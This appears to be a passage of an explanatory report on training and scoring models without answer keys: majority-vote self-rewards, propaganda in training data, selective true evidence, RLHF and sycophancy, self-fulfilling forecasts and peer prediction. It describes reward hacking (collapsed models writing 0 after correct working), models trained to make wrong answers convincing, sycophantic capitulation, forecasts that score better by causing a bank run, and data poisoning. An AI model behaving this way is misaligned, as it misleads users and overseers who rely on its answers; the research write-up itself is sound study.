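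Once a model is about as accurate as the market, training it on prices limits further improvement. Lee and colleagues argue that it is hard for a model trained only on market forecasts to surpass the market, and they propose using prices together with outcomes. A model trained on prices can still surpass the market by averaging out errors that nothing in its input predicts, just as a student model can outperform a weaker supervisor. But if traders regularly overprice exciting events, the model will learn to overprice them too. The developer needs outcomes to detect this problem because it won't show up in the training score.

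## What happens when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself?

Market prices and outcomes both come from outside the model. A developer who has neither, and no answer key, can still train a model by using its own answers as labels. A majority-vote reward does this in a loop:

1. The model answers the same question many times, typically 16 to 64, with some randomness so that the attempts differ.
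2. A program finds the most common final answer, which becomes the label.
3. Each attempt that ends in this answer gets a reward of 1, and every other attempt gets 0.
4. An update makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.
5. The updated model answers the next questions, and its new answers supply the next labels.

Suppose that 14 of 32 attempts give the answer 12, 13 give 15, and the other five all differ. The attempts that gave 12 score above the average reward of 14/32, so the update favours them. If the right answer is 15, the update makes it less likely. Developers use the method anyway because a model's most common answer is right more often than a single attempt.

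### A game in which only agreement counts

The reward depends only on agreement, so this is the livestock-show game with a coordination weight of exactly 1, and any answer that all the attempts share is an equilibrium. Unlike the cards at the show, the attempts all come from one model, and a single update shifts them together.

The equilibrium the model reaches depends on its starting probabilities. Suppose it gives one wrong answer with probability 0.45, the right answer with probability 0.40, and other answers the rest of the time, and each round of training doubles the odds of the answer that wins the vote. After one round, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.55) = 0.62, and the right answer's falls to 0.28. The table compares this case with one where the right answer starts at 0.45 and the wrong answer at 0.40.

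| Rounds of training | Accuracy if the wrong answer starts ahead | Accuracy if the right answer starts ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

A reward for the true answer would have raised accuracy towards 1 from either starting point.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) states a general proposition that, under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the answer the model already favours converges to 1. If that answer is wrong, the model raises its reward without getting better at the task, which is called reward hacking. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the convergence result, assuming that the same answer wins every vote and that every update makes it more likely.

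The first assumption holds only with many attempts per question. With the probabilities above and 32 attempts, the right answer would win the first vote about a third of the time. One such win would put it ahead, at 0.57 against 0.32, and later votes would tend to favour it. When two answers start this close, which one becomes dominant depends partly on chance.

### Early gains and later collapse

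Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with this reward on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on separate competition problems. At its peak, the model scored about twice as high as before training. When it was trained on MATH or on past AIME competition problems, this peak matched the best result from training on true answers. When it was trained on DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, it peaked after 400 to 600 updates at three quarters of the score that training on true answers eventually reached. It then got much worse, while the model trained on true answers kept improving. Performance also collapsed when the model was trained on MATH for more than two passes through the data.

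The reward jumped as accuracy collapsed, so a developer watching only the reward would have thought training was going well. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which in principle prevents full agreement. But Shafayat and colleagues gave this penalty a weight of only 0.001. By the formula that He and colleagues use, a penalty this weak would let the winning answer's odds grow by a factor of up to *e*¹⁰⁰⁰.

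He and colleagues looked for settings that would prevent the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with the majority-vote reward and with four rewards for the model's own confidence, varying the number of attempts, the batch size, the randomness and the strength of the penalty. Accuracy eventually fell in nearly every case. With the most stable settings they found, it fell after about 1,000 updates.

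Some models gain little even at first. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that only models specialised in mathematics made lasting gains from majority voting, and that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did not improve. But Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, raised the same Llama model's score on the MATH-500 test from 39.2% to 46.8%, almost as much as training with true answers did. Zhang and colleagues trained on 7,500 problems and Rahman and colleagues on 1,024, which may explain part of the difference.

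### Answering 0 to everything

When Shafayat and colleagues read the collapsed model's outputs, they found nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer whatever the question. This behaviour is optimal under the reward, because if every attempt at every question ends in the same answer, every vote is unanimous and every attempt earns a reward of 1.

In a clearer case, Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems, and its scores rose for a while before collapsing after about 500 updates. At update 846, the model still worked through the problems, reaching 68.4 grams on one and the formula τ₀/*k* on an unrelated one. Both times it then wrote 0 as its final answer and received the full reward. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues show a similar output, in which a model correctly calculated that 109 + 33 = 142 and then gave 0 as the value.

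These models could evidently still work out the answers, so training had mainly changed what they reported. Because the vote counts only final answers, training did not penalise a mismatch between the reasoning and the conclusion. Zero may have become a focal point because it is a common answer in mathematics, much as pairs of people settled on 50 when they earned points only for agreeing.

A model that always solved every problem correctly would earn the same reward as one that always gave the same fixed answer. But when a problem is too hard for the model, its attempts produce different answers, and giving a fixed answer makes them agree without making the model any better at the problem. Shafayat and colleagues therefore expected harder problems to cause an earlier collapse. When they kept only the easiest third of DAPO, judged by how strongly the model's attempts agreed before training,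 the model trained for three passes without collapsing. It scored comparably to a model trained on the whole set with true answers.

Collapse is also less likely with a small set of questions. Training on just the 30 problems of AIME 2024 didn't cause it. Once all the attempts at a problem agree, each one earns the average reward and the update is zero, so training on 30 problems soon stops changing the model. A large set keeps supplying new problems on which the attempts disagree.

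### Why wrong votes can still give useful updates

The proofs treat each question as if the model trained on it alone. In practice, a developer adds up the updates from a batch of perhaps 256 questions and applies the total to one shared set of parameters. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that combining updates in this way explains why training on votes often works about as well as training on true answers early on.

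They estimate that in batches of 64 to 128 questions, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a question comes from that question's own label. The rest comes from the other questions. Wrong labels therefore matter only if their effects add up.

Whether the errors add up depends on their directions. Thirty errors of equal size in unrelated directions have a combined size of about √30, or 5.5, times one error, while thirty in the same direction add up to 30 times one error. If the batch is four times as large, the total doubles for unrelated errors and quadruples for errors in the same direction. Updates from true answers share a direction, presumably because careful working helps on many problems. If wrong votes come from mistakes specific to each question, their total is small compared with the useful part of the update when the batch is large enough. Private errors on the cards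 at the livestock show cancelled for the same reason, but the board's error did not.

To test this, Wilson and colleagues recorded how each attempt would change the model, then calculated the total update that different rewards would produce from the same attempts. They compared the directions of these updates by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. On five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the expected update from rewarding the majority answer had a cosine of about 1 with the expected update from rewarding the true answer. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the majority-vote update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them.

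They also corrupted true-answer rewards in two ways, using attempts by Qwen3-1.7B-Base. One version reversed the reward for randomly chosen attempts. The other reversed it for the longest correct attempts and the shortest incorrect ones. The table shows the cosine between each corrupted update and the uncorrupted one. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

| Share of rewards reversed | At random | By the length rule |
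|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The expected update still pointed in the right direction when 30% of the rewards were wrong at random, but it pointed slightly the wrong way when about as many were wrong for a shared reason. Whether the wrong votes are wrong in the same way therefore matters more than their share of the total.

Earlier experiments fit this account. Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the true answers in a training set with the model's own most common wrong answers. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% of the labels replaced, but Llama models got worse once 50% were replaced. Because these labels were fixed, a model could not raise its reward by answering 0 to everything. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained a model on six problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence that mostly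 favoured wrong answers. The model still learned to correctly answer two problems that it had previously got wrong and had not trained on.

None of this rules out a later collapse. Wilson and colleagues followed training for only 20 updates, and the collapses came after hundreds. Writing 0 is the same change on every question, so if the habit starts to spread, its effects add up across the batch. Wilson and colleagues also compared the errors in nine successive updates and found a small common direction, so the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated ones would.

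Even over 20 updates, training on true answers worked better than training on majority votes. When Qwen3-4B-Base answered each MATH-500 problem 64 times, its most common answer was right on 74.7% of problems before training, 77.2% after majority-vote training and 84.5% after training on true answers. The gains in single-attempt accuracy were much closer, at 23.7 percentage points for majority-vote training and 26.2 for true answers. Majority-vote training had mainly taught the model to give its usual answer more reliably.

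Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail where misconceptions are widespread. All of their tests used mathematics, where a model's mistakes are often specific to one problem. If a model has learned a false idea that affects its answers to many medical questions, the wrong votes on those questions could all reinforce that idea.

### Tying the reward to something outside the vote

The simplest protection is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues found that true answers for 1% of the problems in DAPO were enough to identify a good stopping point, and that accuracy on different tests peaked at nearly the same point in training.

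Another option is to take the votes from a copy of the model frozen before training. A model that starts answering 0 then gets no reward for it unless the frozen copy also voted for 0. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, this made training much more stable, with results comparable to ordinary voting. But the frozen copy's votes can't improve as the model does. Wilson and colleagues found that these votes were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced much less of the useful update.

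Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tried a compromise in which the votes come from a teacher, a copy of the model whose weights move slowly towards those of the version in training. In a second method, they used another model, Qwen3-32B, to reword each question, and the most common answer to each wording served as the label for the other. A third method combined the two. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen3-8B-Base got right on two tests after training on MATH or on a 14,000-problem version of DAPO.

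| Source of the label | MATH-500, trained on MATH | AMC, trained on MATH | MATH-500, trained on DAPO | AMC, trained on DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.4 | 20.9 | 72.4 | 20.9 |
| Majority vote | 79.8 | 49.1 | 78.6 | 50.0 |
| Vote on reworded question | 81.2 | 51.2 | 78.4 | 51.2 |
| Slow teacher's vote | 80.8 | 53.5 | 80.6 | 54.4 |
| Both | 81.4 | 54.1 | 81.6 | 53.8 |
| True answers | 82.6 | 54.2 | 86.6 | 61.8 |

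On MATH, the combined version came close to training on true answers. On the harder DAPO problems, it made up only part of the difference. Rewording alone kept training stable on MATH but not on DAPO. It makes agreement harder for a model that reacts to superficial wording, but a model that answers 0 to everything still agrees with itself when the questions are reworded. Training with the slow teacher remained stable on both sets. After training on DAPO, the slow teacher gave 80.6% on MATH-500, compared with 78.0% for a frozen teacher.

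The reward can also depend on the reasoning. Zhang, Yao and colleagues divide each attempt into steps and measure the probability the model gives each candidate answer after each step. An attempt gets a higher reward if its steps favour its final answer early and keep favouring it. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, an average of 82% of the steps in correct attempts favoured the attempt's own answer, compared with 24% in incorrect ones. This reward should penalise a model that reasons its way to 142 and then writes 0. But the gain in accuracy was small. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 68.2% on MATH-500, against 67.8% with majority voting, a difference of two problems.

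In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave confident attempts more weight in the vote and reduced the updates from questions where the attempts barely differed any more. These changes raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on three tests from 51.6% to at most 53.8%. Training on the true answers gave 78.7%, but that figure is an upper limit because the models trained on the test questions themselves.

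Rahman and colleagues instead improved the model's starting point by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on reasoning that led to correct answers for 43,500 mathematics problems. Majority-vote training then improved its test scores. Fine-tuning on the same problems without the reasoning didn't have this effect. First training the model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text made the gains larger. In terms of the earlier example, good preparation puts the right answer ahead on more questions before the voting begins.

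In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note that even the stabilised versions tie the reward to the model's own distribution of answers. Unlike scores designed not to reward empty agreement, these versions can still give full reward to a wrong answer that the model shares with its teacher and that every rewording of the question produces.

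He and colleagues think checks outside the model are more promising in the long run for tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding it. For example, a program can test a proposed integral by evaluating it at several points, and the test's reliability doesn't change as the model improves. In an early experiment with a reward based on checking, they saw sustained improvement without collapse, but most claims about health or history can't be checked this way.

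## What if the beliefs being predicted have been manipulated?

The wrong labels so far came from honest mistakes, but anyone who gains from a wrong answer can also cause one on purpose. Suppose the ox weighs 1,200 lb and a cheat repaints an accurate board to read 1,100 lb. The entrants trust the board, so they write guesses that are too low on their cards.

A model could be involved in this fraud in three ways. It may have information about the repainting and correctly predict low cards. It may rely on the board, so that its own estimate of the ox's weight is too low. Or training may reward it when people's cards match a figure it announced, so that it can increase its reward by misleading them. A user who asks about the ox could get a figure that is too low in all three cases, but better evidence about the ox would correct only the model that relied on the board. The model that predicts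 the cards already has an accurate estimate of the weight and needs a different target, while the one rewarded for matching cards needs a different reward.

### Why a planted signal moves opinion more than belief

When entrants are rewarded for agreement, a lie on the board changes what they write on their cards more than what they believe. If the signals are equally precise and half the payoff is for agreement, as before, the lie lowers an entrant's estimate of the ox's weight by 50 lb but the guess on her card by 67 lb.

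The difference is larger when the model has more evidence than a single entrant. If it has twenty independent estimates, each as precise as the board seems to be, the board counts for only 1/21 of the model's estimate and lowers it by 5 lb. The model should still predict that the cards will be 67 lb too low. If it then discovers the fraud, its estimate of the ox returns to 1,200 lb, but its prediction of the cards shouldn't change until the entrants find out too.

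Telling the entrants one at a time may not be enough. Suppose each has privately learned of the fraud but thinks the others still trust the board. An entrant now trusts her own estimate of 1,200 lb, but she expects the average card to be 1,133 lb, so she writes 1,167 lb. The cards are still 33 lb too low on average, although nobody believes the board. A public announcement would correct this, because each entrant would know that the others had heard it.

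The model's twenty estimates protect it only if it counts the false figure once. If the cheat posts a hundred copies and the model counts each as an independent estimate, they make up 100 of the 120 estimates it averages and lower its result by 83 lb. Copies are easy to make, so a manipulator's best strategy against such a model is to repeat one claim in many places.

### False content in training and search data

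The Pravda network, a group of websites that spreads pro-Russian propaganda, published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the network was apparently trying to flood language models' training data rather than reach human readers, a tactic called LLM grooming. TildeOpen's developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of their own training data.

*Puppets or partners?* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which replacing as little as 0.001% of medical training text with misinformation made a model's answers measurably more harmful. Standard benchmarks did not detect the change.

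Researchers disagree about how much the Pravda network has influenced chatbots. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting some answers that flagged the claims as disinformation. The paper tested four chatbots in April 2025 with 13 questions, asked repeatedly and from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited one of the network's sites, usually to debunk the claim or with some caution.

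Nearly all of these citations came in response to questions about obscure claims that reliable outlets had not covered. The researchers therefore blame "data voids", subjects with little trustworthy information, rather than grooming. But the two explanations are compatible. A planted claim gets the most weight where a model has few independent estimates to set against it, so a manipulator can succeed by writing about subjects nobody else covers. The audit also tested chatbots that could search the web, so it provides little evidence about the effect of false articles in training data.

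A newer test found that chatbots debunked state falsehoods about three quarters of the time. In July 2026, NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Half of the questions assumed that the story was true. The chatbots left a false story unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, and the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both. Claude's answers included state-aligned sources more often when they failed to debunk a story than when they succeeded, which suggests that its search results contributed to the failures.

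Evidence about training data comes mainly from state-controlled news, which is one-sided but not necessarily false. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues found text from Chinese state-coordinated media in 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training set. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. To measure the effect of such text, they trained the model Llama-2-13b further on it. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese.

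Commercial models show a matching pattern. Nine people compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English without knowing which was which, and in 75.3% of comparisons they rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China's leaders and institutions. *state media llm*, a rerun by one of the co-authors, found the same difference in every current model tested. It also found that, across 38 countries, the less press freedom a country had, the more favourable a model's answers tended to be in the local language than in English (a correlation of −0.89).

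These results don't show that the models hold false beliefs, because a model that answers differently in two languages may be predicting what each language's writers would say, just as it can predict different text for a forum and a textbook. If so, it is correctly predicting people whose government controls their news. But in the Llama experiment, training on Chinese text also shifted answers in other languages, so the effect was not limited to imitating Chinese writers. In either case, a user who asks in only one language gets the one-sided answer.

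The mix of sources is also changing. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, collected 118 million state-media articles from the web pages used to train language models. Some came from government-controlled outlets and others from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. Among the English articles, the government-controlled share rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Part of the rise reflects a new classification of one large American broadcaster, but with the 2022 classification the share still rose from 33% to 82%. The recent jump happened mostly because independent outlets blocked web crawlers much more than controlled outlets did.

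State media make up only about 0.2% of the English pages, so a model has plenty of other text to learn from, but they make up 17.8% of the Uyghur pages. When Li and colleagues had models answer questions about territorial disputes using one country's state media, the answers moved towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners.

### Misled by true statements

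A manipulator can mislead people without publishing anything false. Suppose twenty people have honestly estimated the ox's weight, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 50 lb. If someone passes on only the five lowest estimates, they will be about 61 lb too low on average. Checking them one by one would reveal nothing wrong, because each is a genuine estimate. The formula for weighing signals by their precision assumes that nobody chose which signals to show.

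In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether selected true evidence misleads language models. The models read true posts about real news events, chosen and arranged to suggest a rumour that no single post established. In one case, posts about a siege in a Sydney café mentioned hostages and a count of 13 people, and the model concluded that there were 13 hostages. Across 1,090 rumours, twelve of the fourteen models accepted the rumour more than 65% of the time, often with high confidence.

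Asking several copies of a model did not solve the problem, because the copies had read the same posts and made the same unsupported inference. When five copies voted, the majority accepted 60% to 75% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. A judging model that saw the original posts and all five copies' reasoning accepted 58% to 70%. A warning that no individual post directly supported the rumour raised the accuracy of the models' decisions by 6 to 29 percentage points. Some of the rumours may have been true, so the acceptance rates measure how often models went beyond their evidence, not how often they were wrong.

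People also influence how others interpret evidence. *Contagious Misinterpretations* (Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026) gives the example of a vaccine that clearly reduces severe illness but doesn't prevent every case. Someone who expects an effective vaccine to keep all vaccinated people out of hospital will read accurate hospital figures as proof that it failed. In the paper's mathematical model, people share such expectations as well as their conclusions, and this can lead a whole group to confidently adopt a view it would have rejected if its members had shared only conclusions. The same process can also correct a group that was misreading its evidence. The model assumes that people revise these expectations only through conversation, not by checking them against the data, which probably makes the effect look stronger than it is.

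### When voters decide the outcome

Manipulated opinion can affect even a forecaster trained on outcomes, because someone has to record each outcome, and on Polymarket that can involve a vote. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes the procedure, which starts when someone proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit. If nobody objects within a set period, between two hours and two days, the proposal stands. If someone objects and the dispute escalates, people who hold a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on the outcome, and those who vote "incorrectly" lose part of their stake.

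No separate authority decides which votes are correct, so a voter avoids the penalty by matching the majority. Suppose a voter is 95% sure an event did not happen, but thinks "yes" has a 60% chance of winning. If she cares only about the penalty, she should vote "yes". The coordination weight is 1, and *SoK* (2025), a survey of such markets, calls the vote a Keynesian beauty contest. The vote usually gives the right answer because the truth is an obvious focal point. Voters submit their choices in secret and reveal them later, which makes copying harder but doesn't stop them from guessing what the majority will say.

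A few large holders can make that guess easy. When the survey appeared, the five largest UMA accounts controlled 45.6% of the votes and the top 13 over 65%, enough to pass a decision. The survey warns that other voters may be afraid to vote for the truth if large holders visibly back a wrong answer. It cites a March 2025 market on whether Ukraine would agree to Donald Trump's mineral deal before April. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* describes that market's settlement as premature and incorrect. Polymarket responded that this was "not a part of the future we want to build".

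Some questions have no clear answer. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) notes that Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi were both declared winners of the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship, but the prediction market allowed only one winner.

A model trained on these outcomes learns to predict how the voters will settle a question. If wrong settlements are rare and unrelated, they hardly matter. With 1% of outcomes reversed at random, an event with a 0.7 chance would appear to have a 0.696 chance. But if voters regularly err in one direction on some kinds of political question, the model will learn that error. Comparing prices with outcomes wouldn't necessarily reveal it, because traders are paid according to the vote and so have a reason to predict the same error. To detect it, the developer would need a record of the events from another source.

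### Rewards for approval

In the cases so far, other people have manipulated the beliefs, but training can also reward a model for changing what people believe. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) observes that training on human feedback explicitly rewards outputs for their effects on evaluators' preferences. An answer can win approval because the rater recognises that it is right, or because it is wrong but convincing.

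Suppose that a model is right 70% of the time, and that raters approve 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72

If training makes the model right 80% of the time, approval rises to 0.78. If training instead makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve 60% of them, approval rises to 0.81 with no gain in accuracy. Training on approval would favor the second change, especially if it is easier to learn. The incentive to make wrong answers convincing disappears only if raters never approve them.

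Jiaxin Wen and colleagues observed this effect in their 2024 paper *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models on human feedback in the standard way, then gave people a few minutes to judge whether each answer was right. After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on questions about long passages and by 18% on programming problems. The developers had not asked for persuasive mistakes. The models are now old, but the arithmetic above applies to any model whose raters can't reliably spot errors.

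### Where sycophancy comes from

A model can also win approval without changing a person's belief, by agreeing with it. Researchers call this sycophancy and usually measure it by checking whether a model gives up a correct answer when a user suggests a wrong one. Many have attributed it to preference tuning, since raters may like answers that agree with them, but others have found it in models trained only to predict text.

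*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) explains much of this disagreement by separating two behaviours. Yao and colleagues tested five families of open models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at each available stage of training. In one test, they added a claim such as "I think the answer is B" to a multiple-choice question. They measured how far the claim shifted the odds towards B, and how large a lead the model's own answer had beforehand. The answer changes only if the shift is larger than the lead.

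Models trained only on text already deferred to such claims, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong. We would expect this from text prediction, because a passage that quotes an expert's answer will often go on to agree with it. Post-training left the ranking of speakers almost unchanged, but made the models' leads two to twenty times larger. The models therefore changed their answers less often in this test, even though most gave the claims at least as much weight as before. A larger lead makes an answer harder to change, whether it is right or wrong.

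In the second test, the user replied to the model's correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Models without post-training mostly kept their answers. The post-trained versions gave up more than half of the answers they had held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. A reply that named a wrong option had a larger effect. Post-trained models followed a wrong suggestion on 12% to 52% of the questions they could otherwise answer when it came with the question, and on 61% to 100% when it came as a reply to their answer.

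Post-training therefore seems to produce this habit of giving in, but preference tuning isn't always the cause. In the Tülu-3 family, the habit was strongest after fine-tuning on examples, and preference tuning reduced it. In the OLMo-2 family, it grew at every stage. Post-training doesn't inevitably produce the habit, since Qwen2.5 gave in to a named wrong option on only about a quarter of its firmest answers. The tests covered small models that answered with a single letter, and models that reason before they answer may behave differently.

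### Forecasts that change the event

A forecaster can improve their score by persuading people even when the target is a fact, if people's beliefs affect that fact. Researchers call it performative prediction when a forecast changes the event it is about.

Suppose that a widely trusted model announces the probability that a bank will fail this month. If it announces less than 0.5, most depositors leave their money in the bank, and the bank fails with probability 0.1. If it announces 0.5 or more, many of them withdraw their money, and the bank fails with probability 0.9. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 would therefore each be exactly right if announced. When a forecast *p* confirms itself in this way, its expected Brier penalty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 for both. Their expected log scores are also equal. Scoring the model only on accuracy therefore doesn't favor the forecast that makes the bank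 less likely to fail.

If a developer simply refits the model to past outcomes, its final forecast will depend on its first one. If the first published forecast is 0.4, few failures will follow and refitting will lower the forecast to 0.1, while a first forecast of 0.6 will cause runs and refitting will raise it to 0.9.

Now suppose a run almost always makes the bank fail, so the probability of failure after an alarming forecast is 0.98. The expected penalty for announcing 0.98 is 0.02, compared with 0.09 for announcing 0.1. The model would score better by causing the run, because a near-certain failure is easier to predict than a probable survival.

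A scoring rule rewards this kind of steering under three conditions: the forecast must affect the event, the outcomes it can cause must carry different penalties, and training must score each forecast against the outcome that announcing it produced. If a developer has the model produce ten forecasts for one month and scores them all against the same recorded outcome, no forecast gains from having changed that outcome. But if the model announces a different forecast each month and the developer reinforces those that score well, training will favor the alarming ones.

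The best-scoring forecast may be inaccurate. If announcing a forecast of *p* makes the chance of failure 0.3 + 0.5*p*, the expected Brier penalty is 0.3 − 0.1*p*. The penalty is lowest at *p* = 1, where the chance of failure is only 0.8.

| Announced probability | Actual chance of failure | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Only a forecast of 0.6 matches the chance of failure that results from announcing it. But the model gets the lowest penalty by announcing that the bank is certain to fail, which overstates the actual chance by 0.2. The Brier score is strictly proper only when the announcement doesn't affect the outcome. A model refit to past outcomes would do better here. Starting from 0, its forecast would move to 0.3, then 0.45, and eventually settle at 0.6.

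Bengio and colleagues propose training that ignores the effects of published predictions, which would remove the incentive to steer. But in the case of the first bank, there would still be two accurate forecasts, and someone would have to choose between them on grounds other than accuracy, such as what happens to the depositors.

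## Can answers be scored for truth when nobody can check them?

Sometimes an answer can only be compared with other people's answers. The simplest approach is to pay people when their answers match, but anyone who expects to be in the minority then does better by lying. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, illustrate this problem with a small example and propose a solution they call peer prediction.

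Their numbers could describe a restaurant that is equally likely to be good or bad. A diner enjoys her meal with probability 0.85 if the restaurant is good and 0.45 if it is bad. Mia doesn't enjoy hers, so she lowers her probability that the restaurant is good from 0.5 to 0.21. But many people enjoy even a bad restaurant, so she still thinks the next diner, Tom, will enjoy his meal with probability 0.54. If a review site pays her for matching Tom's review, she should write that she enjoyed her meal.

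### Scoring a forecast instead of a match

Under peer prediction, the site uses Mia's review to forecast Tom's, scores the forecast against his actual review with a proper scoring rule, and gives Mia the score. The site forecasts a 0.71 chance that Tom will say he enjoyed his meal if Mia says she enjoyed hers, and a 0.54 chance if she says she didn't. The table shows her expected log score if Tom reviews honestly, with probabilities rounded to two decimals. Higher scores are better.

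| Mia's meal | Honest review | False review |
|---|---|---|
| She didn't enjoy it | −0.69 | −0.75 |
| She enjoyed it | −0.60 | −0.66 |

In the first row, an honest review has an expected score of 0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 = −0.69, and a false one has an expected score of 0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 = −0.75. The honest review scores higher because it leads the site to the forecast Mia would make herself. She has to trust the site to do the calculation properly, but she doesn't need to do it herself. If the difference is too small to motivate anyone, the site can multiply all the scores by a constant.

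The argument assumes that Tom is honest, so it shows only that honesty is an equilibrium. If Tom's review has nothing to do with his meal, Mia has no incentive to be honest. The site also has to know how often good restaurants please people and how often bad ones do.

### Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec published a method, the Bayesian truth serum, that doesn't require the organiser to know these probabilities. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. The answer earns an information score:

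ln (share of people who gave this answer / geometric mean of the shares people predicted for it)

A second score rewards the respondent for accurately predicting how others answer. It is the sum over all answers *k* of *x*ₖ ln(*y*ₖ / *x*ₖ), where *x*ₖ is the actual share for answer *k* and *y*ₖ is the share the respondent predicted. The score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

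The information score is higher for answers that are more common than people predicted, and a person should expect her honest answer to be one of these even if it is a minority view. Mia takes her bad meal as evidence about the restaurant, so she predicts that 46% of diners had one. Diners who enjoyed their meals predict only 29%, so Mia expects the average prediction to be too low. In a large crowd of honest diners, she expects an information score of 0.15 for saying she disliked the meal and −0.19 for saying she enjoyed it. A diner who did enjoy her meal expects 0.04 for saying so and −0.34 for lying.

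### Choosing the answer that is more common than predicted

The same comparison can pick out a true answer that most people reject. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets a larger share of the votes than people predicted. In *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd*, McCoy (2018) explains the rule using the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Many people say yes because they know it as a large historic city. Those who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg.

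Suppose that 67% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 95% would if it were. People know both figures but aren't sure which case is real, so their predictions of the yes vote fall between the two and average 81%. Philadelphia is not the capital, so 67% say yes and 33% say no. People predicted that only 19% would say no, so the rule chooses "no". McCoy proves that with two possible answers, a large crowd and ideal reasoning, people always underestimate the vote for the true answer unless everyone gives that answer. This is because each prediction mixes the share that the true answer gets when it is true with the smaller share it would get if it were false.

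Asking people how confident they are can't replace asking for these predictions. The table compares the Philadelphia question with one about Columbia, which is the capital of South Carolina. The votes and confidence are identical for the two questions, but the right answers differ.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
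| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share for yes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The Columbia column is based on the assumptions that 67% of people would say yes if Columbia were the capital, that 17% would if it weren't, and that people initially give it a one-in-three chance of being the capital. McCoy proves more generally that no one can identify the right answer from people's confidence, even with an unlimited number of people who all calculate it perfectly.

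On 490 yes-or-no judgements about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 210 items where the researchers also recorded confidence, it made 21.1% fewer errors than votes weighted by confidence. The improvement over majority voting was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where most predictions were close to an even split. In a 2017 article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the economist Aurelien Baillon pointed out that the rule returns the majority answer if people have no idea what others think.

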